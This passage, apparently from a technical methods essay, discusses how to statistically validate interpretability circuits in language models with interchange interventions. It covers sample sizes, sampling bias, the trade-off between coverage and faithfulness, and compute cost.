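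Asiaee tried both versions on GPT-2 small's circuit for the names task. The score was the share of normal behaviour restored by copying the outputs of 13 attention heads from a normal prompt into a corrupted one. The betting version needed 102 runs to establish that the average score was above 0.90, and the simpler version needed 1,875. Three heads alone recovered almost as much, 0.964 compared with 0.972. Such a result can be statistically secure without testing what any of the heads compute.

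An experimenter who tries several groupings and keeps the best needs a stricter threshold. With seven combinations of feature groups, as in the swaps by Birardi and Paulo, the experimenter could allow each combination a seventh of the permitted error, which raises the required capital from 20 to 140. If the experimenter instead uses the tracing cities to choose one combination, the required capital stays at 20.

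Random sampling is the sensible default for estimating the score, and a separate search can look for counterexamples. Concentrating on swaps that resemble earlier failures biases a plain average. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by the swap's probability under the original plan divided by its actual probability, but this method needed more swaps than random sampling in a comparison on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Establishing that one simplified network's accuracy was above 0.90 took a median of 3,800 swaps when sampling followed earlier failures and 1,217 when it was random. Establishing that another's was below 0.70 took 118 and 88, respectively.

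None of these intervals accounts for a change in the kind of swap. In the same digit network, Asiaee kept the 256 of 512 hidden units that varied most and tested whether the smaller network responded to swaps as the original did. The two networks agreed 99 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 69 per cent of the time when that chance was 50 per cent. Single-variable and joint swaps in the state circuit should therefore have separate scores.

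A large number of pairs also does not make up for a small number of states. Running all 25,600 swaps gives the exact accuracy on those 160 prompts, but other cities and wordings might give a different result. The pairs are not independent evidence about that, because each prompt appears in hundreds of them. New wordings would reduce this uncertainty more than further swaps between the same prompts.

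### Coverage against accuracy

Suppose the state circuit passes on most but not all pairs. The experimenter can report the lower accuracy for all prompts, or restrict the hypothesis to the prompts where it works. Pîslar and colleagues measure this trade-off between a hypothesis's strength, which is the share of inputs it covers, and its faithfulness, which is its interchange intervention accuracy.

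Their main example is a version of GPT-2 small that they trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. One hypothesis is that the model starts by adding the first two numbers, and another is that it starts with the last two. A trivial hypothesis, whose only intermediate variable is the complete sum, was perfectly accurate at every layer, but it doesn't explain how the model calculates the sum. In the middle layers, every other hypothesis was only partly accurate.

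The researchers therefore let different hypotheses apply to different inputs. For each hypothesis, they build a network of inputs and weight the link between each pair 1 if swaps succeed in both directions, 0.5 if they succeed in one, and 0 if they fail in both. They start with the best-connected inputs and add more as long as the average weight stays at the required accuracy. They assign any inputs that no other hypothesis can cover to the trivial one, which doesn't count towards strength.

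On a second task, with 64 logical formulas, no single hypothesis covered more than half of the inputs at 100 per cent accuracy. One combination of two hypotheses covered 75 per cent and another covered 88 per cent. When the researchers required only 80 per cent accuracy, each hypothesis covered all the inputs on its own, so accuracy at that level couldn't distinguish between them.

Suppose that in the state circuit, every swap between different states succeeds unless the donor is one of five states. Then 45 × 49 = 2,205 of the 2,450 ordered pairs succeed, so the hypothesis is 90 per cent accurate across all 50 states. If the five states are excluded, it is 100 per cent accurate but covers only 90 per cent of the states. Both descriptions fit the same results, but the restricted one is more useful if the experimenter can say what the five states have in common, for example that the model rarely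 names their capitals. If a subset is chosen only because its swaps succeeded, its measured accuracy will tend to be too high, so the experimenter should choose the subset using some of the prompts and score it on others.

A graph for one prompt is at one extreme of this trade-off. It is perfectly accurate but covers only one of the 300 prompts in the design, so it is a single point with no links in the network of inputs.

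### Cost, and claims that need no swaps

Tracing is probably the slowest part for a small model. Birardi and Paulo needed 14 to 24 minutes on one modest graphics processor to trace a prompt, measure its features and group them. At that rate, the 100 graphs in this design would take 23 to 40 hours. An expert grouping the features by hand would need about two hours per prompt, or about 200 hours in total.

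The swaps take little compute. The experimenter can store the source activations once, and each swap then requires one partial run of the model and a few more steps to complete the answer. Testing 2,000 swaps in each of ten conditions, including the controls and the different treatments of errors, takes 20,000 runs. Birardi and Paulo ran 44,596 interventions on Gemma 2 2B. Repeating the test on a much larger model would require more resources, mainly because someone has to train a good transcoder for it first. Only Anthropic could run the test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in which its researchers found the circuit, because the weights are not public.

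Some claims don't justify this much work. To find out whether certain features caused one wrong answer, an engineer can just remove them on that prompt and check the answer. They can calculate an edge's contribution to another feature in the local replacement model without an experiment. A graph also doesn't need to pass an interchange test before someone uses it to find candidates for steering, provided that they test the steering itself. One clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all prompts, even if the experimenter has run only a few swaps.

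The test is necessary when the description implies results for other inputs. For example, "The model looks up the state and then recalls its capital" implies that a different state would lead to a different capital. The test isn't needed for "These features raised the logit for Austin on this prompt", which describes only one input.
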